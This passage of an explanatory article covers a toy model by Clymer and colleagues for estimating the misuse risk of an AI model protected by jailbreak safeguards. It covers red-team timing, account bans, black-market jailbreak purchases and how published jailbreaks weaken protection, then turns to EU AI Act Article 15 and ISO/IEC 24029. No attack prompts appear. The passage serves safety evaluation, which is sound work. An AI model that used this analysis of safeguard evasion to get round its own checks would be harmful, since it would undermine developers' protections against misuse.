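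A red team first tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long each takes. The developer measures account bans separately. Testers keep their accounts during the main test, but each ban that would have occurred adds time to the tester's total. The added time is based on how long another team needs to get a new account past the identity checks. If an account takes ten hours to obtain and lasts for five harmful requests, bans add two hours per request.

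The developer then estimates the expected harm per year:

risk = a × D × P

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, and P is the average probability that an attempt succeeds. P depends on how long people are willing to keep trying. Safeguards lower P by adding time to every attempt. If someone needs answers to r requests and would reach a certain chance of success after t hours with an unguarded assistant, safeguards raise that time to t + E(r) hours, where E(r) is the time spent evading them, and some people give up before then.

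The result that matters is the uplift, which is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. (The paper's formula for the second risk uses the success curve for the unguarded assistant, apparently by mistake.)

The dollar cost of a jailbreak also matters, because a novice could buy one instead of searching for one. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer therefore pays rewards for reported jailbreaks and buys any on black markets that a novice could afford. FAR.AI's unsuccessful searches established only that a universal jailbreak would cost more than about $14,200 on average, so someone with a budget of $30,000 might still be able to afford one.

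Safeguards can also fail after release, when far more people are looking for weaknesses. The developer keeps testing and promises to fix the problem or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is heading above its limit. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing and making the safeguards useless. The risk took three months to pass the limit, because each attempt to cause harm takes a long time. That figure depends on their example settings. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats for future work.

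### Why 40 times the effort does not mean a fortieth of the risk

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute needed about 40 times as long to jailbreak the second of two systems as the first. In Clymer and colleagues' model, how much this extra time affects risk depends on how often attackers have to repeat the work.

The following figures are invented. Suppose 100 people a year start planning an attack, and the share still working after t hours is e^(−t/400). With an unguarded assistant, the plan takes 400 hours and 100 harmful requests. Without an assistant, it takes 1,600 hours. One in ten of those who finish succeeds. The unguarded assistant then adds

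100 × 0.1 × (e⁻¹ − e⁻⁴) = 3.50

successful attacks per year. The table shows how many a guarded assistant adds if finding a jailbreak takes 10 minutes or 400 minutes.

| When an attacker needs a new jailbreak | Added attacks per year, 10 minutes each | Added attacks per year, 400 minutes each | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never, because someone else has published one | 3.50 | 3.50 | none |
| Once | 3.49 | 3.43 | 2% |
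| After every three requests | 3.44 | 1.90 | 45% |
| For every request | 3.35 | 0.51 | 85% |

An attacker who needs only one jailbreak spends an extra six and a half hours on a 400-hour plan, which deters few people. The third row shows the effect of fast detection. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks, and its experts estimate that a novice can use at most three answers a day. Each jailbreak then yields at most three answers, so the attacker needs 34 jailbreaks.

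The reduction can also be larger than 40-fold. If the plan needed 200 requests, each with its own 400-minute jailbreak, evading the safeguards would take 1,333 hours. The assistant saves only 1,200 hours, so an attacker would finish sooner without it and the added risk would be zero.

Sharing jailbreaks weakens the link between effort and risk the most. If search times are exponentially distributed with an average of 400 minutes, 40 people searching at the same time will find the first jailbreak in 10 minutes on average. Once one of them publishes it, everyone else can use it without having to search, until the developer blocks it. Doubling the number of attackers would also double the added attacks per year in every row of the table, although the percentage reductions would stay the same.

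Clymer and colleagues call their approach a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and warn against relying on results that are sensitive to its details. The model assumes that the number of attempts stays fixed even after someone publishes a jailbreak, but an easy method might attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

### What law and standards require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifetime. In the instructions for use, providers must state the accuracy levels and how they measured them. They must also make their systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with backup systems, and protect them against attacks, including adversarial examples where relevant. The article sets no numerical threshold, norm or ε. The European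 Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

As of October 2026, Article 15 is law, but providers do not yet have to comply with it. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to the car's braking system, because cars have their own approval rules. The Act only requires the Commission to consider requirements like those in Article 15 when it adds to those rules.

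ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of documents on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, a standard from 2023, explains how to use formal methods. The tester states a property, such as a stable output over a given range of inputs, and tries to prove that the network has it. Neither part sets a minimum level of robustness. ISO later began work on a third part, about statistical methods, and its catalogue lists the current status.

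The series is voluntary. Under the AI Act, only harmonised European standards listed in the EU's Official Journal give a provider a legal presumption of compliance. Whoever writes the safety case still has to choose the perturbation set and the acceptable failure rate, and justify both for the application.
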